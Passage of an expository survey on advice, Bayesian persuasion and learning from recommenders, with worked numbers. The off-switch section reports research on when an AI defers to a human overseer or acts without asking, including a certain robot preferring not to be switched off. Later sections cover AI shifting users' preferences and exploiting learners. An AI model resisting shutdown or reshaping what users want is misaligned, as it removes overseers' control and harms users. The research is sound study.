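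Experiments with algorithmic advice test the premise more directly, because researchers can compare how well people do alone, how well they do with the advice, and how well they would do if they always followed it. A Bayesian who knew how accurate she and the algorithm were would do at least as well with the advice as she would by ignoring it or always following it. People often fall short of this. Guo and Spiess report that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies found that people and AI systems together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone.

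People may still have done better with the advice than without it. A principal who earns 0.7 alone and would earn 0.8 by always following the advice earns 0.75 on average if she tosses a coin each time to decide whether to follow. That is more than she earns alone but less than she would earn by always following. The meta-analysis also covers only systems from 2024 or earlier. A better system raises what people could earn by always following it, but they benefit only if they notice the improvement and rely on the system more.

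Overriding an algorithm should improve a decision when the person has relevant information that the algorithm lacks. Guo and Spiess cite a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which many judges nevertheless underperformed when they overrode algorithmic recommendations. Those judges would have done better to follow the recommendations, at least in the cases where they overrode them.

Later research has examined how to design advice for people who weigh it badly. Guo and Spiess describe work by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), who found that people with private information weighted an algorithm's advice naively, and that showing them which features the algorithm used reduced this bias. Other work that year measured how much an extra signal could raise the best payoff a decision maker can attain. A 2026 follow-up used this measure to fine-tune a language model to pick out the information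 in a supervisor's context that an existing agent's recommendation leaves out.

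## Utilities that are unknown, varied or changing

Two patients can agree on every probability and still need different advice, because a mistake would harm one of them more. The obedience inequality contains the principal's utility, so a rule that is obedient for one person may not be for another.

Suppose again that the state is 1 with probability 0.3 and that the recommender is right 80% of the time. Action 0 now has a utility of 0 in either state, while action 1 has a utility of 1 in state 1 and −L in state 0. L is 1 for bold users and 4 for cautious users. Both kinds choose action 0 if they decide alone, and get 0. Following the recommender gives an expected utility of 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.2 × L, or 0.24 − 0.14L. This is a gain of 0.10 for bold users and a loss of 0.32 for cautious users.

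The rule is obedient for every user whose L lies between about 0.11 and 1.71. Below that range, mistakes do so little harm that a user should always choose action 1. With an L of 0.05, for example, she gets 0.265 by always choosing action 1 and only 0.233 by following the rule. Following can also raise the average payoff while making some users worse off. If 80% of users are bold, it raises the average by 0.016, although every cautious user expects to lose 0.32.

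The recommender can avoid harming anyone by reporting the probability of state 1 instead of naming an action. He says 63% where he would have said "1", and 10% where he would have said "0". Action 1 is worth taking above 50% for a bold user and above 80% for a cautious one, so bold users gain 0.10 and cautious users stay at 0. This is Good's theorem applied to each user separately, and the recommender doesn't need to know anyone's utility. If he has to recommend the same action to everybody, he can keep cautious users from losing only by always saying "0", and then bold users gain nothing.

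A user who is given a probability has to know her own threshold to decide what to do. If she can't work it out, she needs a recommendation tailored to her utility. For a cautious user, following a recommendation raises expected utility only if the recommender is right at least 90.3% of the time.

People may also want something from an advisor besides the right action. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 participants a values questionnaire and used it to build three AI advisors for each of them. The first recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for other reasons, and the third used the participant's values to argue for the opposite option. When participants chose which advisor to ask about everyday dilemmas, they picked the third most often, in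 40% of cases. They chose no advisor more often when the advisor would act for them (38% of choices) than when they would consult it (12%). The study didn't measure outcomes, so we don't know whether the most popular advisor would have served participants well.

### Private and public recommendations

A user's *type* is whatever distinguishes her from other users, such as her utility function or her private information. Suppose half the users are bold and half are cautious, and the recommender knows the state. Like the prosecutor, he wants as many people as possible to choose action 1. If he knows each user's type and can advise her privately, he uses the prosecutor's rule, recommending action 1 in state 0 as often as he can while she still follows his recommendations. Bold users then choose action 1 with probability 0.6 and cautious users with probability 0.375, and neither type gains from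 the recommendations.

*Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (2016) defines a public recommendation as the special case in which everyone receives the same signal. The signal can still list a different action for each user, but everyone sees the whole list. In *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (2019), each user updates on the signal before taking the action that is best for her. An announcement that raises the probability of state 1 to 50% persuades only the bold users, while one that raises it to 80% persuades everybody. If there are equal numbers of each type, the recommender does best to aim for 80%.

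| What the recommender does | Bold users choose 1 | Cautious users choose 1 | Bold users gain | Cautious users gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises each type privately | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes one public announcement | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Reveals the state | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Bold users gain from the public announcement because the recommender also has to convince people who are harder to persuade. If more than 62.5% of the users were bold, the recommender would aim for 50% instead, and nobody would gain. Both arrangements guarantee every user at least her baseline, but any gain above it depends on who else hears the recommendation.

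*Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) points out that public announcements suit large populations, such as voters, and people who tell each other what they have heard. Talking to each other can protect users from private advice. Suppose the recommender recommends action 1 to bold users whenever he recommends it to cautious users, and sometimes to bold users alone. A bold user who hears "1" and learns that her cautious neighbour heard "0" can then infer that the state is 0, and she will ignore the recommendation.

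### Types that only the user knows

If the recommender can't tell which users are bold, he can't rely on asking them, because a bold user who answers truthfully gets a rule worth nothing to her, but if she claims to be cautious she gets one worth 0.225. He therefore has to offer a menu of rules from which each type will choose the one meant for her.

When users have two actions and their utility is linear in the state, such a menu achieves nothing that a single public announcement couldn't. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016) proved this in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*. In their model, the state ω lies between 0 and 1, and a user who acts earns ω − r, where r is a cost that only she knows. Her expected utility is at least what it would be with no information, since she can ignore the advice, and at most what it would be if she saw the state. It is also a convex function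 of her cost, because she picks the best of several options whose values are linear in that cost. They show that a single announcement can produce any convex function between the two bounds.

They also work out which announcement is best for the recommender. Suppose he wants users to act but may also give some weight to their utility. If the density of costs is log-concave, as it is for uniform and normal distributions, he should reveal every state below some threshold and say only "above the threshold" for the rest. The table shows how much users gain from this if the state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.6.

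| User's cost | No information | States above 0.6 pooled | State revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0.011 |

Users with costs below 0.6 lose nothing to the censorship, because they would act in all the pooled states anyway, but the user with a cost of 0.85 learns nothing she can use. The recommender discloses more when his interests are closer to the users'. Kolotilin and colleagues apply the model to a government that decides which media outlets may broadcast, and find that its best policy is the same whether people can follow every permitted outlet or only one.

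Menus can serve the recommender better than announcements when users have three or more actions. The *Supplement to "Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver"* (2017) explains why with an example, to which we add numbers here. Suppose patients choose between no treatment, a drug and surgery based on the severity of their illness, which is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. One patient wants the drug from 0.2 and surgery from 0.6, while another wants them from 0.4 and 0.8. The menu offers one test for each patient, which reports whether the severity is below, between or above that patient's two cutoffs.

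A third patient would ideally switch at 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose each step up in treatment changes her payoff by the severity minus her cutoff for that step. Either test then leaves her 0.0125 short of the payoff she would get if she knew the exact severity. An announcement that gave the first two patients all the information they want would have to report where the severity falls relative to all four cutoffs. She could then switch at 0.2 and 0.8 and fall short by only 0.0025. With the menu, she can't combine the tests, but she still does at least as well as with no information. The supplement shows that every menu is equivalent to an announcement when there are only two states and two actions. Therefore, no menu can get the recommender more than 0.375 from the bold and cautious users.

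A type can also be a source of information that the recommender can't see. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) describes a marketing platform whose customers also read a review site. The platform observes only whether each customer buys. It announces its rule in every round, varies the rule for a while to learn how customers respond, and then settles on one. Its total shortfall after T rounds, compared with a platform that knew from the start how the review site worked, grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on the average shortfall per round therefore roughly halves when there are sixteen times as many rounds.

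That guarantee is for the platform, and customers have a different one. They never expect to do worse than with the review site alone, because they know each round's rule and update on both sources. But they may do worse than before once the platform has learned about them. If the recommender in the earlier example learns which users are bold and can then advise each user privately, the bold users lose their 0.225.

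### A decision maker who doesn't know what is good

So far the principal has known her own utility, while the recommender may not have. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reverses this. A robot is meant to do what is best for a human overseer but is unsure what that is. It can take an action worth U to her, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and let the overseer, who knows U, decide whether to switch it off. The robot is the principal because it chooses whether to rely on her, and the overseer is the recommender, although the utility at stake is hers.

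If the robot decides alone, the result is worth max(E[U], 0). A rational overseer allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring to her is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Deferring is never worth less than deciding alone, and it is worth strictly more whenever U might have either sign. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the reasoning is the same as in the theorem on free information, because the robot learns the sign of U from her choice.

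Suppose U is 2 or −1 with equal chances. Acting without asking is worth 0.5 and deferring is worth 1. Now let the overseer make the wrong choice with probability e, whichever value U has. Deferring is then worth

½ × 2(1 − e) − ½ × e = 1 − 1.5e,

which falls to 0.5 when e is 1/3. If she errs more often than that, the robot serves her better by ignoring her. The obedience condition gives the same threshold. After she says "stop", the probability that U is 2 equals e, so stopping is the better choice only if 2e − (1 − e) is at most 0.

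A robot that is certain of U can learn nothing about it from its overseer. If it is sure that U is 2, deferring to an overseer who errs 1% of the time is worth 1.98, so it prefers to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worry that a robot that is wrongly certain makes the same calculation. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the human sends the robot a signal about her preferences. If she is not fully rational, the robot in this version leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

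People probably err less when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with an overseer who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and a higher β means more mistakes. In the example, deferring no longer raises expected utility once β reaches about 2.4. At that point, the overseer stops the good action 30% of the time and allows the bad one 40% of the time.

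For a robot whose belief about U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive a formula for what it gains by deferring:

gain = σ² E[h′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here h(U) is the probability that she allows the action, h′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's own best guess. The first term is the expected utility gained because her interventions depend on U. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and falls to zero if her choices don't respond to U. The second term is the expected utility her interventions would lose if they were random. The paper's example of an overseer who shouldn't have the switch is a toddler being driven to preschool by a self-driving car.

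Making the robot as uncertain as possible, as the formula might tempt designers to do, can lead it to defer when acting would be better. Suppose U is really 2 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise, and the overseer errs 20% of the time. Acting then has an expected utility of 1.7, and deferring has 1.42. A robot that wrongly thinks the two values of U are equally likely expects 0.7 from deferring and 0.5 from acting, so it defers and lowers her expected utility by 0.28. This is the problem of wrong priors again, because following her maximizes expected utility under the robot's prior but not under the correct one.

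### When each side knows something

The overseer in the off-switch game knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side have private information. In its main example, an AI assistant has code that would delete some files for a user. The user knows which version of an operating system she runs, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

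| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, a user who hears only "May I run it?" should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant decides alone, the average is at best 0.5, so deferring beats the assistant's baseline, as the guarantee requires. But the user and the assistant can do better still if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, because the user can then infer from a question which code it is. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the best they can do without further communication. Even a perfectly rational user is therefore better off with an assistant that sometimes acts without asking her.

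If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would allow only the two good combinations and earn 8/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can make the decision alone without any loss, even if it doesn't know the whole state.

Better information never lowers the best payoff the user and assistant can reach together, but it can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant should always ask a user who knows only whether she has some form of version 1 or version 2, and the average payoff is 1. If she knows the exact version, the best plan is for the assistant to run one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. Garber and colleagues warn that simple measures meant to make an AI defer more may therefore backfire, and that designers have to weigh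 a higher payoff against the AI's willingness to defer.

They also consider a user who doesn't ask herself why the assistant is consulting her. Giving such a user more information can lower the joint payoff. All their results assume that there is only one decision and that consulting the overseer does not itself lower the payoff.

### Advice that changes what people want

A recommender can also change the utility function itself. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, but seeing one would make him a conspiracy theorist who wants more. Each showing is worth −100 by his original utility and 100 by his new one. Suppose that showing him nothing is worth 0 by either. Three showings are worth −300 by his original utility and 300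 by his new one. If we judge each showing by the utility he has when it begins, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

Bob will willingly follow each recommendation after the first, because by then it is the best action according to his own utility. Checking the obedience condition with the utility he has after hearing the advice won't reveal the problem, since a recommender can meet that condition by making people want whatever he recommends. The proof of the guarantee uses the same utility function on both sides of every inequality. The guarantee therefore holds for Bob's original or changed utility if the rule is obedient under that same utility, but it doesn't determine which of the two should count.

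Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers.

| Utility used to judge the advice | Argument for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The one she has at each moment | She is the one living through that moment | It can pay to turn her into someone easier to please |
| The one she ends up with | People often judge better in hindsight | Any conversion she ends up glad of counts as a success |
| The one she starts with | The recommender gains nothing from changes of mind as such | She can't outgrow her old views, and may still change for the worse |
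| The ones she would have had without the advice | People change naturally | The advice can't help her improve on those utilities, and may still influence her badly |
| The one she has at each moment, if the advice leaves its development unchanged | This rules out influence | There may be little left to recommend |
| The one she has now, looking one step ahead | The recommender can't plan to exploit a later change | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
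| One that somebody has picked as correct | It settles the question | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it may still lead her away from it |
| All those she might come to have, with none worse off than if the recommender did nothing | It harms no possible version of her | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Judging by the initial utility can keep a person in a life he hates, as Carroll and colleagues show with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He then finds that he hates the life, but the assistant keeps him in it because his original self would have wanted that. Likewise, if Bob had started using the system after his conversion, it would have tried to keep him a conspiracy theorist.

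Several of these standards resemble existing practice. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to the standard that judges each outcome by the user's utility at the time. They prove for a simple class of problems that such a system will act to change users if it plans far enough ahead and the change permanently raises the average payoff it can get. Shortening the planning horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait even though this makes users trust its recommendations less. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this problem.

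The last standard in the table requires the guarantee to hold under every utility. This can be very restrictive. The only action that could safely be recommended to both the bold and cautious users was to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues find the same problem with Bob, whose original self objects to every showing, so the system may never show him anything. Tutors and therapists also change what people want, often for the better, and this standard would forbid the change if any possible version of the client preferred to be left alone.

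Payoffs and probabilities alone don't determine whether a recommender's influence is good or bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same payoffs and probabilities. For example, the recommender might suggest concerts instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob might dislike classical music until he has heard some. Most people would then judge the recommender differently, even though every number is the same.

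Later work therefore considers why preferences change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, which an AI system should take into account, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. A change that results from careful deliberation would usually count as legitimate. If someone's answers merely vary at random, the system should not adjust to each new answer. To apply this distinction, a designer has to know why the preferences changed, which can't be determined from the answers alone.

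Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reject the search for one utility to satisfy. They cite research showing that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preferences were weak to begin with, and that people judge a treatment differently depending on whether its results are described as survival or mortality. Even asking people what they want can therefore change what they want. Kanwal and Tran propose regulating how AI systems influence preferences over time, so that the changes are coherent, based on accurate beliefs, open to endorsement on reflection and protected against manipulation.

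These criteria would probably exclude Bob's conversion, because it depends on false beliefs. They help less with Derek, who knew from the start that poetry might make him unhappy. His younger self endorses the plan on reflection but his older self regrets it, so someone still has to decide whose judgement counts.

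## Principals who learn from repeated advice

When the same kind of decision comes up many times, a principal can use her experience in place of a known prior and a known recommendation rule. For example, a commuter who checks a traffic app every morning has no exact prior over road conditions and doesn't know how the app picks a route, but after a few months she knows how its suggestions turned out. The guarantee she gets from experience is weaker because it covers only her total utility over all the rounds.

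### Regret and the record

Suppose there are T rounds. In round t the recommender names sₜ, the principal takes action aₜ, and the state turns out to be ωₜ. Her *regret* is how much more the best single action would have earned:

regret = max over actions b of Σ [u(b, ωₜ) − u(aₜ, ωₜ)],

where the sum runs over the rounds. *Contextual regret* compares her with the best fixed map d from recommendations to actions, so d(sₜ) replaces b. *Swap regret* compares her with the best fixed way of replacing the actions she took, so φ(aₜ) replaces b, where φ assigns a substitute to each action. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, explain the difference by the rounds that each measure looks at. A learner with low regret does about as well as the best single action overall. One with low swap regret also does about as well as the best single action on each set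 of rounds in which she took the same action.

The recommender who swaps 3 and 4 shows how much the measures can differ. If each of the four states occurs 25 times in 100 rounds, a principal who always follows him earns 50. Any fixed action would have earned 25, so her regret is −25. She would have earned 100 by taking 4 whenever she took 3 and 3 whenever she took 4, so her swap regret is 50. Her contextual regret is also 50, because her action always matches the recommendation.

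For a principal who follows, zero swap regret is the obedience condition measured on the record. It means that for every action a he named and every alternative b,

Σ [u(a, ωₜ) − u(b, ωₜ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the rounds in which he named a. If we divide by T, each state counts in proportion to how often it occurred together with that recommendation. The obedience inequality has the same form, with the probability μ(ω)π(a | ω) where the record has a frequency.

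A short record can mislead a principal. In the matching example, someone who follows a recommender with 60% accuracy for 100 rounds should score 10 points fewer than someone who always chooses 0. The standard deviation of that difference is about 6.7 points, so in about 8% of such records following the advice does at least as well as always choosing 0.

Deng and colleagues recount that if all the players in a game have low swap regret, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium, while low regret alone leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium. These are the two equilibrium concepts for mediated play, so players can end up behaving as though a mediator had advised them, even if there is none.

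### What a learner can count on

Suppose the states come independently from a prior that the principal doesn't know, and the recommender can't influence them. Let b* again be the best action under that prior. One of the maps in the definition of contextual regret takes b* whatever the recommendation, and this map earns the baseline on average in every round. A principal whose expected contextual regret is at most R therefore earns, per round, at least

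baseline − R/T.

The proof makes no assumptions about the recommender, who may change his rule every day, lie, or adapt to the principal's past actions. If he keeps one rule, she also does nearly as well as if she had known the prior and the rule and chosen the best action given each recommendation, because that policy is itself a fixed map from recommendations to actions.

She can keep R small by running a separate learning procedure for each recommendation. Each procedure tries the actions, notes what they earned after that recommendation, and gradually favours the better ones. Lin and Chen show that this works even if she sees only the payoff of the action she took and never learns the state. With |A| actions, a good procedure has regret of order √(|A|n) after n rounds. If there are |S| possible recommendations, the total is largest when each comes up equally often, in T/|S| rounds. It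 is then |S| × √(|A|T/|S|), or

√(|A||S|T).

Low swap regret takes longer to reach. Lin and Chen's measure lets the substitute action depend on both the recommendation and the action taken, and its order is |A|√(|S|T). The table shows both kinds of regret per round, for utilities between 0 and 1. The formulas omit a constant that depends on the algorithm, and we assume this constant is 1.

| Actions | Recommendations | Rounds | Contextual regret per round | Contextual swap regret per round |
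|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 2 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

A bound of 1 or more is uninformative, since no one can lose more than 1 per round. In the matching example, the baseline is 0.7. The learner is guaranteed an average of at least 0.5 after 100 rounds, the same as she would get by tossing a coin, and at least 0.68 after 10,000 rounds. If the recommender is right 80% of the time throughout, these guarantees rise to 0.6 and 0.78, and she can be sure of beating her baseline only after about 400 rounds. Learning algorithms often do better than these bounds, which cover the worst case.

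### One ruinous round

Low regret over many rounds does not guarantee a good result from any single decision. A contextual regret of 200 over 10,000 rounds averages only 0.02 per round, but it would allow 200 wrong decisions in a row. By contrast, a principal who knows the prior and the rule expects at least her baseline from each decision, including the first. A patient who will choose a treatment for a rare disease only once has no later rounds to make up for losses from experimenting.

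The bounds are also proportional to the largest possible difference in utility. Suppose a tipster gives 99 correct tips on one-dollar bets and then a wrong one on a 200-dollar bet. A principal who has learned to follow him loses 101 dollars overall, when she would have broken even by never betting. Her payoff in a round could range from −200 to 200, so the bound of 20 for 100 rounds becomes 20 × 400 = 8,000 dollars, well above her loss. She could protect herself by limiting her stakes, but she would have to do so before knowing she needed to.

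Ruin is worse still if it ends the game. Deng and colleagues assume that payoffs add up over the rounds, as is usual in results of this kind, but a firm that goes bankrupt in round 50 can't make up the loss in rounds 51 to 100.

### What the recommender can get from a learner

Lin and Chen study repeated advice from the recommender's side. The recommender knows the prior, sees the state in each round, and can choose a new rule every time without announcing it. The principal knows neither the prior nor the rule and responds with a learning algorithm. U* is the most the recommender could get in a single round if he committed to a rule and the principal responded optimally. For the prosecutor, who wants as many convictions as the judge will accept, U* is 0.6.

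If the principal's contextual regret is low, the recommender can get nearly U* per round by using one fixed rule. He doesn't need the power to commit, because she learns from experience what his recommendations are worth. But he can't use exactly the rule that is best against a fully informed principal. That rule leaves the judge indifferent after "convict", so she could always acquit without regret.

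To be safe, the prosecutor has to leave her something to gain. Suppose he recommends convicting all the guilty and few enough of the innocent that following "convict" earns the judge m per round more than acquitting everyone. If her average contextual regret is δ, she can disregard at most a share δ/m of those recommendations. His conviction rate is then at least

(0.6 − m)(1 − δ/m).

A larger m directly reduces his convictions but makes her more likely to comply. The best choice is m = √(0.6δ), which guarantees him 0.6 − 2√(0.6δ) + δ. This matches Lin and Chen's formula for a persuasion problem of the same form and explains why their general guarantee falls short of U* by an amount of order √δ.

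With δ = 0.02, the prosecutor recommends convicting about 27% of the innocent instead of 43%, and can be sure of a conviction rate of about 40%. The judge is then right in at least 79% of cases, compared with 70% if she knew his rule and he chose the one that most favoured him. Here she gains from not knowing his rule, because he has to make the value of his advice obvious enough for her to learn it. If he were confident that she would comply anyway, he could make his advice less valuable to her.

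He can't do much better than U* either. If she convicts more innocent people than guilty ones, she would have earned more by always acquitting. So if her average regret is δ, the innocent people she convicts can outnumber the guilty ones she convicts by at most a fraction δ of all defendants. The conviction rate is therefore at most 0.6 + δ, however he changes his rule. For δ = 0.02, it is between 0.40 and 0.62.

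Lin and Chen prove a similar upper limit for any number of actions, provided that the principal has low contextual swap regret. They sort the rounds into groups by what she heard and what she did. Because her swap regret is low, her action in each group was nearly the best one for the states that occurred. The recommender could have produced the same outcome with one fixed rule that sent a separate message for each group, and she would have been responding almost optimally to it. A rule that changes over time can therefore earn him at most slightly more than U*. The general constants are loose, and for the judge they give a limit of about 0.6 + 15δ.

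### Exploiting a long memory

Many popular learning algorithms are *mean-based*, which means they nearly always take the action with the highest total payoff so far. Deng and colleagues name multiplicative weights, follow-the-perturbed-leader and EXP3 as examples. These algorithms have low regret but may have high swap regret, in which case a recommender can earn much more than U*.

Lin and Chen prove this with two equally likely states, A and B, and three actions, L, M and R. One of the principal's payoffs depends on how closely her algorithm keeps to the leading action, and we set that payoff to 0.1 here.

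| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal, state A | 0.1 | −1 | 0 |
| Principal, state B | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommender, state A | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Recommender, state B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The recommender wants the principal to take R in state B, where she should take M. Lin and Chen list the recommender's payoff from M in state A as −2, but their proof uses 0. The result depends on the value being 0, because with −2 his gains and losses would almost cancel.

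He can't expect more than 0 against a principal who responds optimally. She is willing to take R only if B is no more likely than A, and R then earns him at most 0 on average. So U* is 0. Her baseline is also 0, because M and R each earn her 0 on average under the prior, and L earns her less.

Suppose they play 4,000 rounds, with each state occurring 1,000 times in each half. In the first half, he sends message 1 in state A and message 2 in state B. Halfway through, he switches the messages without telling her.

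| Half | State | Message | She takes | Rounds | Her total | His total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 1 | L | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| First | B | 2 | M | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Second | B | 1 | L | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Second | B | 1 | R | 900 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Second | A | 2 | M | 1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |

By the middle of the game, L has earned her 100 after message 1, while M would have lost her 1,000 and R would have earned 0. From then on, the state after message 1 is always B, so each such round lowers L's total by 1. After about 100 of these rounds, L's total falls below R's. M would now be right every time, but making up its first-half losses would take all 1,000 rounds. She therefore switches to R for the remaining 900 rounds, as he intended.

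After message 2, M starts the second half with a lead of 1,000. It loses 1 in each round but stays ahead until the end, so she goes on taking it although it is now wrong every time. (The table leaves out her occasional experiments and short delays in switching.)

The recommender earns 1,800, or 0.45 per round, although no fixed rule could have earned him more than 0 against a principal who responded optimally. The principal earns 1,100 in the first half and loses it all in the second, so her total is 0, the same as her baseline. Her contextual regret is also 0, because no fixed map from messages to actions would have earned more. The guarantee for learners with low regret therefore holds, and the recommender's gain hasn't pushed her below her baseline.

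Her swap regret measures what she has missed. All 900 rounds in which she took R were in state B, so taking M instead would have earned her 900. A learner with low swap regret would have noticed that M beats R on exactly those rounds, and the recommender would have gained little from switching the messages.

The upper limit on the adviser's payoff doesn't determine what the principal would have earned in that case. He gets 0 whether he reveals the state in every round or reveals nothing, so he has no reason to prefer either. She would earn 0.55 per round if he always revealed the state and 0 if he revealed nothing.

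### Other repeated games

Deng and colleagues had found the same pattern in ordinary repeated games between a learner and an opponent who tries to exploit her. The opponent's *Stackelberg value* is the most he could get by committing to a strategy to which she then responds optimally. Under mild assumptions, he can get close to this value against any learner with low regret. He can't get noticeably more if she has low swap regret, but in some games with three actions he can if she is mean-based.

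A learner with only two actions is safe if she has low regret. The only ways to replace her actions are to always take the first, always take the second, or swap them. Her gain from swapping them is the sum of her gains from the other two replacements. Low regret limits both of those gains, so it also limits swap regret. This is the repeated version of the earlier result that a recommendation between two actions is worth following exactly when it is obedient. It also explains why low regret alone was enough to protect the judge.

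A mean-based learner's opponent can predict her next action from the running totals of her actions, and he can steer her because his own actions change those totals. Deng and colleagues describe his best plan mathematically but leave open how to compute it. They build on Braverman and colleagues (2018), who studied a seller who repeatedly faces a mean-based buyer. Such a buyer may end up paying more for an item than it is worth to her, as Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020) point out in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*.

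An opponent of a learner with low swap regret gains little from such plans. According to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), his best long-run reply is to play his Stackelberg strategy in every round. But his payoff may fall to the Stackelberg value very slowly as the learner's swap regret vanishes (*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, 2026). The learner also needs to meet stronger conditions if she has private information or if each round consists of several moves. Lin and Chen's upper limit likewise assumes that the principal has no private information, so it doesn't cover a judge who has heard her own witness.

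### Without a common prior

Lin and Chen still assume that the states come from one prior, which the recommender knows. Camara and colleagues drop this assumption. In their main example, a drug company designs a trial for each new drug and a regulator decides whether to approve it. The drugs can arrive in any order and need not follow any probability distribution. After each decision both sides learn how good the drug was, even if the regulator rejected it, although real regulators rarely find out whether a rejected drug would have worked.

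A regulator without a prior has to take its baseline from the record. If a third of the drugs turn out to be good, always rejecting would have been right two thirds of the time, and a regulator with low regret does about as well. A company that knew this proportion in advance could use the prosecutor's rule, and the regulator would gain nothing from the company's advice.

The company wants to do as well as it would have done with the best fixed trial. That comparison depends on how the regulator would have behaved if the company had used that trial all along. Ordinary regret holds the other side's moves fixed, so it doesn't account for such reactions. The regulator's regret would have the same problem if the company's later trials depended on her past decisions. Camara and colleagues therefore let the company commit to trials that depend only on the quality of past drugs.

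An ordinary regret bound is also too weak to make a well-informed regulator predictable. Even if she had private information that would let her judge every drug correctly, she could reject everything because of one early trial she disliked and still do as well as the best fixed decision. Camara and colleagues therefore require low *counterfactual internal regret*, which compares her performance with the best her own information allows. They infer what she knows from how she would have behaved under other trials, since useful information should eventually affect her behaviour.

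The company then forecasts the quality of each drug from the record and designs the trial as if the forecast were a common prior. It leaves a margin ε in case the regulator's response is only nearly optimal. The amount by which it falls short of the best fixed trial, per round, is of order

ε + (1/ε)(her regret + forecast errors + rounding errors).

If the bracket adds up to 0.01, the best margin is its square root, 0.1, and the shortfall is about 0.2. The square root appears for the same reason as in the prosecutor example, where the prosecutor also had to give up some convictions to make compliance more likely.

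The forecast errors shrink only in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so making them ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If the company also has to account for what the regulator knows, the errors include a factor that grows exponentially with the number of possible trials. With two decisions and ten trials, that factor is 2²⁰, about a million. The factor disappears if the regulator knows no more than the company. If she may know more and the company can't tell what, a further loss remains no matter how many rounds they play.

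### Calibrated forecasts

The learner must do a lot of work to get these guarantees, and she loses a lot of utility in the early rounds. A recommender can do the work for her if he gives *calibrated* forecasts. It rains on 70% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

A principal who treats such forecasts as correct, and takes the best action each time, has no swap regret. In the rounds where she chose some action *a*, each forecast implied that *a* was the best choice, and the states occurred as often as forecast. So no other action would have done better over those rounds. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) credits this result to Foster and Vohra (1997). She doesn't have to know the prior or the recommender's rule, and users with different utilities can rely on the same forecasts.

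Foster and Vohra (1998) also showed that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run whatever the weather. This is surprising because an adversary could make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, and every forecast would then be wrong. The forecaster avoids this by choosing at random between neighbouring forecasts, so the adversary can't know in advance which one he will give.

A principal can also make the forecasts herself. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) studies an agent who forecasts what the other side will do and responds optimally to her own forecasts. Her swap regret is then at most roughly equal to her calibration error.

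Full calibration can be more than a user needs. Suppose a forecaster says 90% on half the days and 60% on the other half, and it rains on 70% of the first group and 80% of the second. He isn't calibrated, but his forecasts average 75% and it rains on 75% of the days. Someone who can bet on rain at even odds accepts every day, and she wins as often as she should expect from his forecasts. Someone else is offered a bet that wins 15 cents if it rains and loses 85 cents if it doesn't. She accepts only on the days when he says 90%, and loses an average of 15 cents per bet.

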